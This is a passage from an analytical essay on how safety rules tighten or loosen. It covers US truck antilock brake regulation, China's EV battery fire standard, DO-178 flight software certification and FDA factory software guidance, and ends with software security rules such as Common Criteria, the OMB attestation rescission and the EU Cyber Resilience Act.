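| 1970 (proposed) | 217 ft |
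| 1971 | 245 ft |
| 1976 | 293 ft |
| 1978 | No limit, after the ruling |
| Before the 2009 rule | 355 ft for a loaded tractor |
| 2009 rule | 250 ft for about 99% of tractors |

The last two figures come from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*. The comparison is rough because test conditions changed over the period, but the agency took nearly four decades to return to about the limit it had first adopted.

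The 1978 loosening fits neither of the usual explanations well. It followed safety data, but the data showed that the remedy was unreliable, and nobody had shown that the original danger was under control. Industry pressure brought the case to court, but the industry could cite real failures.

### Testing antilock brakes in ordinary service

After the ruling, American manufacturers stopped developing antilock systems for heavy vehicles. One supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. Removing the requirement thus eliminated most of the American market in which makers might have fixed the faults. Development continued in Europe, where several countries began requiring antilock systems on new types of heavy truck in October 1991.

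NHTSA meanwhile set out to collect the evidence the court had asked for. Clarke's *Reliability, maintainability and durability of heavy truck ABS systems* describes a trial that began in 1988 with 200 tractors with antilock brakes, which 17 fleets ran in six American cities for two years. Five suppliers each equipped 40 of the tractors. NHTSA later added trailers, and it followed similar vehicles without antilock brakes for comparison. It collected the fleets' maintenance records, fitted recorders to the vehicles and interviewed drivers and mechanics.

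| | Tractors | Semitrailers |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with antilock | 200 | 50 |
| Comparison vehicles without it | 88 | 35 |
| Distance covered with antilock | 39.8 million miles | 4.0 million miles |
| Share needing antilock work in normal service | 63% | 46% |
| Cost of that work per mile | 0.046 cents | 0.044 cents |
| Increase in total maintenance cost | Under 1% | Under 2% |
| False or unexplained warnings | 290, on 88 vehicles | 15, on 12 vehicles |

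Most of the work was inspections and adjustments, and only 19 major antilock components failed on the tractors. NHTSA said this matched European experience, which had led it to expect between 4 and 20 failures. But the European rate it quoted, one or two failures per 1,000 vehicles a month, implies only five to ten for 200 tractors over two years. The American result was still good, but the number of failures was about twice the top of that range.

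NHTSA also took the drop in false warnings between the two parts of the trial as a sign that reliability had greatly improved. The rate fell by almost four-fifths per vehicle but only halved per mile, because the trailers covered less distance.

New systems still often arrived with faults. The Federal Highway Administration's rule *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Antilock Brake Systems* (1998) reports that 116 of the 200 tractors had problems with installation or early design. Four of them had the antilock computer's power supply wired through the starter. The truckers' association argued that the trial understated the trouble fleets would have, and the delivery company UPS said that 40% of a sample of its new antilock vehicles arrived with the warning light on. NHTSA replied that simple adjustments might have fixed many of these.

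In the follow-up survey, probably the most informative result, antilock worked on 97% of the test tractors in the 13 fleets that still maintained the systems. In three fleets that had stopped maintaining them, it did not work on two-thirds of the tractors, about as bad as the worst spot checks of the 1970s. The newer equipment was reliable only if mechanics maintained it, and in 1998 the FHWA made maintenance a legal duty.

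Failures had also become less dangerous. When a newer antilock system failed, the truck's ordinary brakes normally still worked, and NHTSA no longer planned to require the aggressive front brakes that had made failures so risky. In a few incidents, however, defective antilock parts impaired the ordinary brakes.

The trial resolved the court's question about reliability, but the vehicles in the tractor trial had only 14 crashes between them, too few to show that antilock brakes prevented crashes. To estimate the safety benefit, NHTSA used reconstructions of real crashes to judge which ones antilock brakes might have prevented.

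### The requirement returns

In 1991 Congress told the government to begin a rulemaking on truck brakes, including antilock brakes. NHTSA issued its rule in March 1995. The rule required antilock brakes on tractors built from March 1997, on trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses from 1998, and on vehicles with hydraulic brakes from 1999. By then, six of the seven major American makers of heavy trucks had announced that antilock brakes would be standard on at least some of their tractors.

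The truckers' association had asked for a slower start, partly so that fleets could try different systems first. But when the association and others petitioned for changes later that year, they generally accepted the requirement itself, according to NHTSA (1995). The association had helped to defeat a similar requirement seventeen years earlier.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *ABS Accounts for 3% Crash Reduction* (2010) reports on a later NHTSA evaluation that used crash data from seven states. Antilock brakes on the tractor reduced police-reported crashes by an estimated 3%, but there was too little data to judge antilock brakes on trailers. If 10% to 15% of crashes involved a loss of control under braking, and the whole reduction came from those, antilock brakes prevented between a fifth and a third of them.

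### Thermal runaway and China's battery standard

An electric car's battery pack contains many cells. If one overheats, perhaps because of an internal short circuit, chemical reactions inside it release heat, which speeds up the reactions and releases more heat. Eventually the temperature rises out of control, which engineers call thermal runaway. The heat can start the same process in neighbouring cells, and the whole pack may catch fire.

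China's first mandatory standard for electric-car batteries, GB 38031, dates from May 2020. In its main fire test, the tester forces one cell into thermal runaway. The 2020 version allowed the pack to burn if the car warned its occupants at least five minutes before they were in danger. The version that came into force on 1 July 2026 does not allow the pack to catch fire or explode in this test, as electrive's *Stricter EV and battery standards take effect in China* (2026) reports.

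The change followed from a decision to protect more than the car's occupants. According to the official drafting note of April 2024, experts had agreed to extend the aim of the test to protecting property and infrastructure, and to cover parked cars as well as moving ones. A five-minute warning lets people get out of a moving car, but it does little for an empty car parked in a garage or for the building above.

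The note explains the consultation draft, and the final standard made some adjustments. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, confirms the main tests in the final version:

| Test | 2020 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| One cell forced into thermal runaway | Warning five minutes before danger | No fire or explosion |
| Blow to the underside of the pack | No test | Added |
| Short circuit after 300 fast charges | No test | No fire or explosion |

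In the draft, the car still had to give a warning within five minutes of the runaway starting. No visible smoke was allowed to enter the cabin before the warning or for five minutes after it. The tester had to observe the pack for at least two hours and until no measuring point was hotter than 60°C.

For the underside test, the drafters collected 317 cases of damaged packs and chose a steel hemisphere 30 mm across, which hits the pack with 150 joules, roughly the energy of a 10 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. The fast-charging test applies to cells that can charge from 20% to 80% in under 15 minutes. The drafters arrived at the test's 300 charges by dividing 120,000 km of driving by 400 km per charge. Firms disagreed about whether repeated fast charging makes a cell more dangerous.

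These tests do not guarantee that a battery will never burn, although some coverage, such as MeinMMO's *China has just solved one of the biggest problems of electric cars*, calls the batteries "guaranteed not to catch fire or explode". The runaway test starts with a single cell, but a bad crash may damage many at once. Under the draft, makers could also choose whether to trigger the runaway by piercing the cell with a nail, heating it from outside or heating it from inside. If none of these three recommended methods set off a runaway, the pack passed. Liu Guibin, an official of the standards committee, told China Automotive News that the runaway test addresses batteries that ignite by themselves, while other tests cover crashes, flooding and external fires.

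### When feasibility sets the level

According to the drafting note, the drafters agreed unanimously that banning fire in the test was feasible because a survey had found that 78% of firms already had the technology by February 2024. Huanqiu reported that the survey covered 36 car and battery makers, so about 28 had the technology. Another five or so expected to have it in 2026 or 2027, which left about three.

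China issued the standard in March 2025, a year after the survey, so the share may have been higher by then. But technology held in reserve may not have been fitted to every car, and the survey does not show how many models on sale would have passed. The draft allowed for this by giving already approved models an extra year after the standard took effect.

A rule set in this way can keep getting stricter even if the product's risk is stable. Suppose a regulator sets the limit on stopping distance at whatever four in five makers can achieve. When the industry learns to stop trucks in 10% less distance, the regulator can shorten the limit by 10%, whether or not crashes have become more common. A long safe record would not loosen such a rule, because the regulator never based the limit on how dangerous the product was. Under the ratchet theory, rules tighten only after accidents, but this kind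 of rule can tighten when engineering improves.

Accidents also matter. Chinese drafters cited continuing fires as the number of electric cars grew, though they gave no rate of fires per car. The fires help explain why the committee wanted a stricter rule, and the survey explains why it thought it could demand one so soon.

Firms with more advanced technology have reason to support rules that tighten as engineering improves. When the Chinese committee reviewed the 2020 standard in 2021, more than half the firms that responded suggested changes, and stricter requirements on the spread of thermal runaway were among the main suggestions. CATL, the world's largest maker of car batteries, led the group that drafted the revision. Battery Industry's *China to introduce stricter EV battery standards in 2026* reports that CATL said it already had the necessary technology, while the development costs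 could be too high for smaller firms and lead to consolidation. In the American case, makers of antilock brakes generally backed the requirement, and opposition came mainly from truck buyers and small manufacturers, who worried about cost.

CATL's role deserves suspicion, but it doesn't show that the standard exists to protect CATL. If 28 of 36 firms could already meet the main requirement, so could most of CATL's rivals in the survey. A stronger objection is that a regulator guided only by feasibility has no reason to stop raising requirements. Almost any improvement becomes feasible eventually, including ones that cost far more than they are worth, so someone also has to compare the benefit with the cost.

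NHTSA estimated that antilock brakes would cost $400 million a year for equipment and $232 million in extra running costs. It expected them to prevent $458 million to $553 million in property damage and save 320 to 506 lives. On those figures, the net cost per life saved was well under $1 million, even before counting injuries avoided. The later 3% estimate covers only antilock brakes on tractors, so it cannot confirm the forecast for all heavy vehicles.

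The price had also fallen. In 1975 bus and truck operators put the cost of antilock brakes at $1,200 to $1,500 per truck. In 1995 NHTSA estimated $857 for a tractor, after taking three systems apart to see what each component cost to make. Adjusted for inflation, the drop was much larger. Better engineering can therefore justify a stricter rule both by making the equipment work and by making it cheap enough to be worth requiring.

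The drafting note for the Chinese standard gives no comparable estimate of costs or of fires prevented. Containing a thermal runaway is clearly valuable, particularly in cars parked under homes, but without those estimates it is uncertain whether the benefit justifies the cost for the firms that were furthest behind.

### A higher standard with less to prove

A rule can demand better performance while requiring less work to prove it, or the reverse. In 1978 the court objected to the way makers had to prove compliance, as well as to the brakes. NHTSA specified the test track's friction using a tyre that nobody made any more, and a real road's friction changes with time and use. So to be sure of passing an official test, makers had to test their trucks on roads slicker than the standard specified. Small firms that turned a bare chassis into a dump truck or cement mixer could not afford to road-test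 every vehicle, yet the regulations described no other way to show that they had taken due care.

When NHTSA brought back its antilock requirement, it considered proving performance entirely through road tests on dry, wet and icy surfaces at different speeds and loads, but concluded that so many tests would be impractical. Instead it required the antilock equipment itself, which it defined by what the system must do, and added one road test for tractors only. In that test, the driver brakes fully at 30 mph or slightly less on a slippery curve, and the tractor must stay in its lane in all three attempts.

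A firm finishing a dump truck had to make sure it had antilock brakes, but could rely on the brake manufacturer's assurance that the system complied. The firm's trucks therefore had to meet a higher standard, while the firm had less to prove. Requiring specific equipment also had a drawback, since it shut out makers of non-electronic devices that could not sense wheel slip. NHTSA returned to the question of proof in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2003), a rule on antilock performance that addressed a gap left in 1995, when the curve test did not apply to single-unit trucks.

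The Chinese revision required more proof overall, including new tests and documents, but the drafters also removed steps that gave them little information. They proposed to drop a requirement to power up the battery partway through the salt-spray test, because the test is meant to show whether the pack is safe afterwards. Only packs mounted under the car would need the underside test.

The two countries also differ in who checks the proof. In China, the industry ministry, which also produced the driver-assistance standard, decides whether a model can be sold. American truck makers certify their own brakes, and NHTSA lets them rely on engineering analysis or computer simulation instead of a road test.

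## Aircraft control software and factory software

Airliner makers must produce more evidence about their flight software than they did in 1982, when the first standard for it appeared. But in 2025 the FDA told medical device makers that they could test much of their factory software less. Unlike wear in a truck brake, a software fault is there from the day someone writes it, and it causes trouble only when a particular input triggers it, perhaps after years of good service. A fault in flight software may crash an aircraft within minutes, whereas an inspector may still catch a mistake caused by factory software.

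### Grading software by the harm it could do

The aircraft standard, DO-178, comes from RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Regulators certify whole aircraft and engines, not software by itself. They accept DO-178 as one way, but not the only way, for manufacturers to show that the software works as intended.

The aircraft's maker first works out what would happen if each function stopped or did the wrong thing. The worst effect determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet:

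| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) | Objectives in DO-178C (2012) | Needing an independent check in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 66 | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some on board, or a crew barely able to cope | 65 | 69 | 18 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | 28 | 26 | 2 |
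| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At Level A, developers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They must also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. An independent check is done by someone other than the person who wrote the work, though both may work for the same company. Level A differs from Level B mainly in who does the checking, since it has only two more objectives but twelve more independent checks.

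Level A also demands tests of every condition in a decision, known as modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has armed the panels or the engines are in reverse. Four tests are enough:

| Test | On the ground | Panels armed | Engines in reverse | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
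| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for arming the panels, and tests 3 and 4 for reversing the engines. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can meet the rule.

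Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the rule makes testing thorough and also helps reveal problems in the requirements and the code. Testers must derive the tests from the written requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests miss a branch, either the requirements are too vague or the program contains code that should never run.

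Most of the tightening happened in the standard's first ten years. According to *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a presentation by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, the 1982 edition offered general best practices. The 1985 edition described how to develop and verify software and defined three levels, and the 1992 edition, DO-178B, introduced the objectives and five levels.

DO-178C changed much less. AdaCore, which sells programming tools, says in *What is DO-178C?* that the drafters meant to make certification neither harder nor easier. The number of objectives rose at the top three levels, but one of the additions at Level A, a check on machine code that developers cannot trace to their source code, was already implicit in DO-178B. DO-178C also came with supplements on newer techniques. The one on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, explains when a proof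 can count towards certification.

### Three billion hours

By 2011, according to Rushby, investigators had not blamed software error for any crash of an airliner in passenger service. Decades of such experience did not lead regulators to loosen their requirements, because the failure rate they want is so low that even this record cannot demonstrate it.

FAA guidance says that a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. It puts this at about one per billion flight hours. Rushby gives one explanation for the figure. Earlier airliners had a serious accident about once per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 possible catastrophic failures leaves one per billion hours for each.

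By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take *n* hours without a failure, where

3/*n* = 1/1,000,000,000, so *n* = 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate 3 billion flight hours. After any significant change to the software, the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. To reliably distinguish such a system from one ten times worse, they would need to see about three failures, which would take 342 years with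 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered ways to get the answer sooner. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment with six programs, each fix to one of them tended to cut its failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. Even if that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear. For the other five programs, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

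Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people writing to the same specification can make related mistakes. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

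Testing can't establish independence at these failure rates either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

The argument depends on both the extreme target and the speed of flight software, which processes ten or more inputs a second. Some safety systems act only rarely, and their targets are easier to test. Rushby notes that nuclear regulators typically accept random testing to show that protection software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can measure reliability in at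 least one meaningful case, and that developers who only follow a standard in such a case may miss ways to reduce risk.

### Judging the process instead

Because nobody can measure the failure rate in advance, DO-178 relies on process evidence, records of how people specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software. This is a sensible substitute because careful work should produce fewer faults, but nobody has shown how meeting 71 objectives leads to one failure in a billion hours, or how many more failures would result from meeting only 62. In the slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby objects that developers who can't demonstrate how well they have done will show "how hard we've tried" instead. Rushby saw little evidence of which practices work, or that doing more of them is better.

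One way to connect the process to a failure rate is to split the chance of failure into two parts:

chance of failure ≤ (chance that the software has a dangerous flaw) × (chance that it fails if it has one)

Aircraft certification sets the second factor, the chance that flawed software will fail, at 1. The development process then has to keep the chance of a flaw as low as the target failure rate. Rushby (2011) doubted that the process achieved this. Software had contributed to several serious incidents after far fewer than a billion hours in service, which suggested that recent software failed about once in ten million hours, or more often. If testing the complete aircraft already keeps the chance that flawed software will fail below 1 in 1,000, Level A may reduce the chance of a flaw only to about 1 in 10,000.

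Rushby admits to taking shortcuts in this calculation, which mixes failures per hour with failures per use. Still, it shows that a good safety record isn't enough to determine how much the standard contributes. Crashes should also be rarer because aircraft companies are few and experienced, investigators study every accident, and designs change slowly.

The standard mainly checks whether the code matches its requirements, and it seems to do this well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of that check. They trace the failures to the requirements, in which engineers had overlooked a danger or specified the wrong response to it.

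This is probably why the standard has not loosened much despite decades of good service. If nobody knows which objectives prevent crashes, a regulator can't tell which ones it could safely drop. Keeping all of them is reasonable when a mistake could kill hundreds of people, but the industry may be doing some expensive work for no benefit.

### Lighter rules for light aircraft

The FAA loosened the requirements for small aircraft because strict standards were keeping useful safety equipment out of them. Pilot error causes most small-aircraft accidents, often because the pilot has lost track of the terrain or the weather. Warning systems and better displays can help, but their makers had to meet reliability standards that the FAA had borrowed from large transport aircraft, and few owners could afford equipment that met them.

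In March 1999 FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Installations in Part 23 Airplanes* (1999) introduced easier standards for small aircraft. The agency expected safety to improve even if the equipment failed more often, because the accidents it prevented should far outnumber those it caused. The pilots' association AOPA had supported the draft, according to AOPA's *Regulatory Brief*. The 2011 version, FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), gives these limits for an aircraft's main systems:

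| Typical aircraft | Catastrophic failure, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | Under 1 in a million | C |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | Under 1 in 10 million | C |
| Over 6,000 lb | Under 1 in 100 million | B |
| Commuter aircraft | Under 1 in a billion | A |

The FAA derived the first limit from accident records, much as Rushby explains the airliner figure. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flight in poor visibility. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, and the agency divided that rate among ten possible catastrophic failures. People in light aircraft therefore get less protection from faulty equipment partly because flying in them was already more dangerous. The trade-off is easier to defend when the equipment addresses the main cause of that danger.

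Field evidence can also show that equipment meets the lower target. Showing a failure rate below one per million hours takes three million hours without a failure. If 10,000 light aircraft with the same equipment each fly 100 hours a year, they reach that total in three years.

The FAA's evidence that the change worked is encouraging but indirect. In a 2011 circular, the FAA cites a study of Capstone, a programme that tried out new avionics in Alaska, as showing lower accident rates. It also says the equipment would have been too expensive without the easier standards, but gives no figures. The study supports the equipment, but the case for the easier standards also depends on the claim about cost.

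A later amendment clarified the rules for optional equipment and aimed to reduce the burden of certifying it. The software level still depends on the effect of a failure, even when the equipment is optional. The FAA points out that a flight management system may be optional and still cause a catastrophe if it fails.

### Delegated checks and the 737 MAX

For airliners, the FAA kept the written standard the same but gave manufacturers more of the checking. It has long relied on company engineers whom it approves. These engineers may know a system better than any outsider, and using them lets far more people take part in the checking, though Rushby noted that the arrangement might look like a conflict of interest. In 2005 the FAA began delegating more widely, also letting manufacturers run whole certification units on its behalf.

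Boeing had such a unit when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA delegated much of the certification work to it. A new function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic. In the MAX's two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control.

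Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical but egregious example of flawed requirements, because nobody had properly dealt with the danger from one faulty sensor. Checking the code against its requirements could not have solved this, since software that met them exactly could still crash the aircraft. The grading system also depends on judging accurately how bad a failure would be. If engineers underestimate the severity, every later step may be less rigorous than it should be.

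In December 2020 Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it inside these units, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with their work. Before the FAA delegates certain decisions about critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose details of any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the crew.

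The law therefore tightened the rules on who checks the work and what they must be shown, but it kept delegation. The FAA still depends on company engineers for much of the work. Its own staff could also misjudge how pilots will react, but an outside reviewer has less reason to accept an assumption that saves the company money. The history also resembles Coffee's curve for financial rules.

### Factory software

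Medical device makers use software to order materials, control machines and record defects. The law requires them to validate this software, which means establishing that it is fit for its intended use. Separate rules cover software sold as a medical device. In September 2025 the FDA issued final guidance that lets makers match the amount of testing to the risk. *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reports that the agency added examples but turned down several requests to change how the guidance treats particular software and tools.

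The current version, FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), replaced it in February 2026, a day after a revised quality regulation took effect. It asks makers to consider each function separately. A function poses a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that makes a device unsafe. These examples come from the guidance:

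| What the software does | What happens if it fails | High process risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders materials, which a qualified person checks before use | The person should reject the wrong materials | No |
| Reorders materials and checks them itself | The wrong materials could go into a device | Yes |
| Graphs defects, while separate inspections stop faulty products | The graph is wrong, but the inspections still work | No |
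| Controls a temperature essential to the device's safety | The device could be unsafe | Yes |

For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests more rigorous methods, such as scripted tests with written steps and expected results. For the rest, a tester can often explore the software freely or try likely mistakes, then write a short summary. In the FDA's defect spreadsheet example, a tester typed text into a field meant for numbers, and the row immediately showed an error. The maker added a rule to block text, repeated the test and accepted the spreadsheet.

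If a software supplier has tested its product well, a maker may need no further tests for some low-risk functions. Monitoring the software after installation can also reduce the initial testing. The FDA recommends using the software's own logs as records instead of screenshots.

The FDA's earlier guidance already encouraged a risk-based approach, so the new guidance loosens manufacturers' habits as well as requirements. The agency says manufacturers wanted clearer expectations and faster methods, and that it visited factories and looked at other industries. It does not report how often factory software fails or how many failures the old tests caught. The case for loosening therefore rests mostly on reasoning about the consequences of failure, with little field evidence.

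The reasoning is sound for the low-risk examples. The spreadsheet error is visible at once, a person checks the materials before anyone uses them, and a faulty graph does not put a defective device into a patient. A maker can tolerate more mistakes in such software because it has a good chance of catching them before they hurt anyone. MCAS had almost none of this protection. Its mistakes took effect in flight, no later inspection could undo them, and the pilots had little time to work out what was wrong.

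The weak point is that the manufacturer rates the risk itself. It may overestimate how carefully a tired inspector checks the materials, much as Boeing overestimated how quickly pilots would respond. The risk can also change when the factory changes but its software stays the same. If the manufacturer replaces the person who checks materials with a barcode scanner, the reordering system becomes high-risk, and the manufacturer has to test it more thoroughly.

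## Software security: requirements set against attackers

A fault in flight software or a factory program causes harm only when ordinary use happens to trigger it, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for the trigger. Past experience is therefore a much weaker guide to security than to reliability, and regulators have had little sound evidence for loosening or tightening the rules.

### What attackers do to a clean record

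Suppose a login program has a flaw that lets in anyone who types one particular string, which a random entry would match once in a billion billion tries. If people log in ten billion times a year, they will trigger the flaw by accident about once in 100 million years. But someone who finds the flaw by reading the code can use it the same afternoon, against every copy of the program. The rule of three assumes independent trials under stable conditions, and neither assumption holds when an attacker is choosing what to type.

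It makes more sense to measure attackers' effort in years of skilled searching. Suppose they succeed at a constant rate per year of searching. After *E* years without a success, the rule of three puts that rate below about 3/*E*, so another *F* years could produce up to about 3*F*/*E* successful attacks on average.

If a program has survived 100 searcher-years of effort in each of the last ten years, *E* is 1,000. If attackers put in 100 searcher-years next year, the upper limit is 0.3 successful attacks. If better tools let them do the equivalent of 2,000, the limit rises to 6, and the same clean record is compatible with an almost certain break-in. Even these limits are optimistic, because a new tool may find kinds of flaw that earlier searches could not, and victims do not notice every break-in.

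Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the old and new versions of the software, and then attack people who have not updated. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers increasingly use AI for this. The researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

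The time available for updating is shrinking too. VulnCheck, a security firm, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another firm, Rapid7, found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two results differ so much that the firms are probably counting different things.

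### From assurance levels to protection profiles

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, mainly for government buyers. An accredited laboratory examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. Evaluations traditionally carried an assurance level from 1 to 7. Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* explains that each level set the type and amount of evidence the maker had to give the laboratory. According to NATO, evaluators also looked at how the maker developed the product and how vulnerable the product was to attack, depending on the level.

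A high level therefore meant that evaluators had looked closely at what the maker submitted, which might be only a small part of the product. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* describes how makers chose which part to submit, typically a narrow one, and then advertised the level without mentioning what it covered. For example, a firewall maker could submit the part that filters traffic and leave out the remote administration page, which an attacker would try instead.

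Evaluation was also slow. GovLoop's *Common Criteria* puts a level 4 certification at 12 to 18 months, long enough for some of the hardware to go out of date. Each certificate applies to a particular version, so a maker that fixed a flaw found after certification was selling a version the laboratory had not examined.

The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), replaced the levels with protection profiles. A profile lists the security functions and tests for one type of product, and the maker must comply with it exactly. Government agencies write the profiles with vendors, academics and laboratories (NSA, 2023). Forum Systems dates the change to October 2009, while Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* says NIAP stopped accepting evaluations by level in 2013. NIAP therefore probably phased the levels out. Black Box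 adds that NIAP wanted results that makers could achieve and laboratories could repeat.

Other countries moved the same way. In early 2009 the United States recognised foreign certificates up to level 4, according to NIAP. In September 2012 most countries in the recognition agreement said they would lower the limit to level 2, according to the encyclopedia entry *IEC 15408*. The current standard, ISO/IEC (2022), still includes the levels as ready-made packages.

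After the change, evaluators examined products less deeply, but makers that had been choosing easy targets faced a higher standard. Corsec calls the profiles "different, not less secure". That is plausible, but Corsec advises companies on certification, and none of these accounts compares breaches before and after the change. A fixed list of tests that every firewall must pass probably protects better against common attacks than a deep study of whatever part the maker picked. Attackers can also learn from the list what the laboratories do not test, so somebody has to keep it up to date.

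Few products go through the process at all. NIAP had 52 profiles and evaluated 81 products in the 2024 fiscal year.

### A promise from suppliers, made and withdrawn

In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds software, which many US federal agencies used to manage their networks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the attack led to a new requirement for companies selling software to the government. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, told agencies to get a statement from each supplier that it followed certain secure development practices. The government approved a standard form for these statements only in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

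The secure software attestation requirement was broad but provided weak assurance. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) describes it as a self-attestation, meaning suppliers vouched for their own work.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, ended the demand on 23 January 2026. His memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), rescinded the original memorandum, M-22-18, and its companion, M-23-16. Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, or require a supplier to provide a list of its software's components on request.

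"Unproven" is fair, since the standard form was less than two years old and nobody had shown that it prevented attacks. But that doesn't show that the danger has passed, and Vought offered no data on either point. The stated reasons were mostly about cost and administration, so this was pressure-driven loosening.

Two sources weaken the cost argument. Writing for the industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner said the form had not been especially burdensome. The group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework for secure development. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the change to increase uncertainty for suppliers, because each agency can now ask for something different.

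### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone the other way with a law covering most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to computer programs. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the European Commission's explanation that many products were badly secured and did not get updates in time. The Act requires makers to consider security from planning through to maintenance, and to deal with flaws that emerge after sale. Its duties arrive in stages, according to European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*:

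| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Governments start appointing the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report attacks and serious incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Target for having enough assessment bodies across the EU |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties apply |

A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

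Even under this much stricter law, most software gets no premarket review. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, only products particularly important for security may need an outside assessment before sale. For the rest, the maker applies the CE mark to show compliance, and national authorities enforce the rules once the product is on the market.

Products sold before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the Act unless the maker substantially modifies them later. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the reporting duty still covers these products, even ones the maker no longer supports. The maker has to report only what it knows, and need not search its old products for problems. This could recreate the incentive in Figueroa and colleagues' model, where a firm stops looking for harm because finding it only brings trouble.

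Pressure to loosen the Act began before most of it applied. One developer quoted by Tsai objected to providing free security updates for at least five years, a period the developer said restarts with every purchase. In November 2026, a German press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), called for slimming down the Act to relieve medium-sized companies.

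### Why software went so long without review

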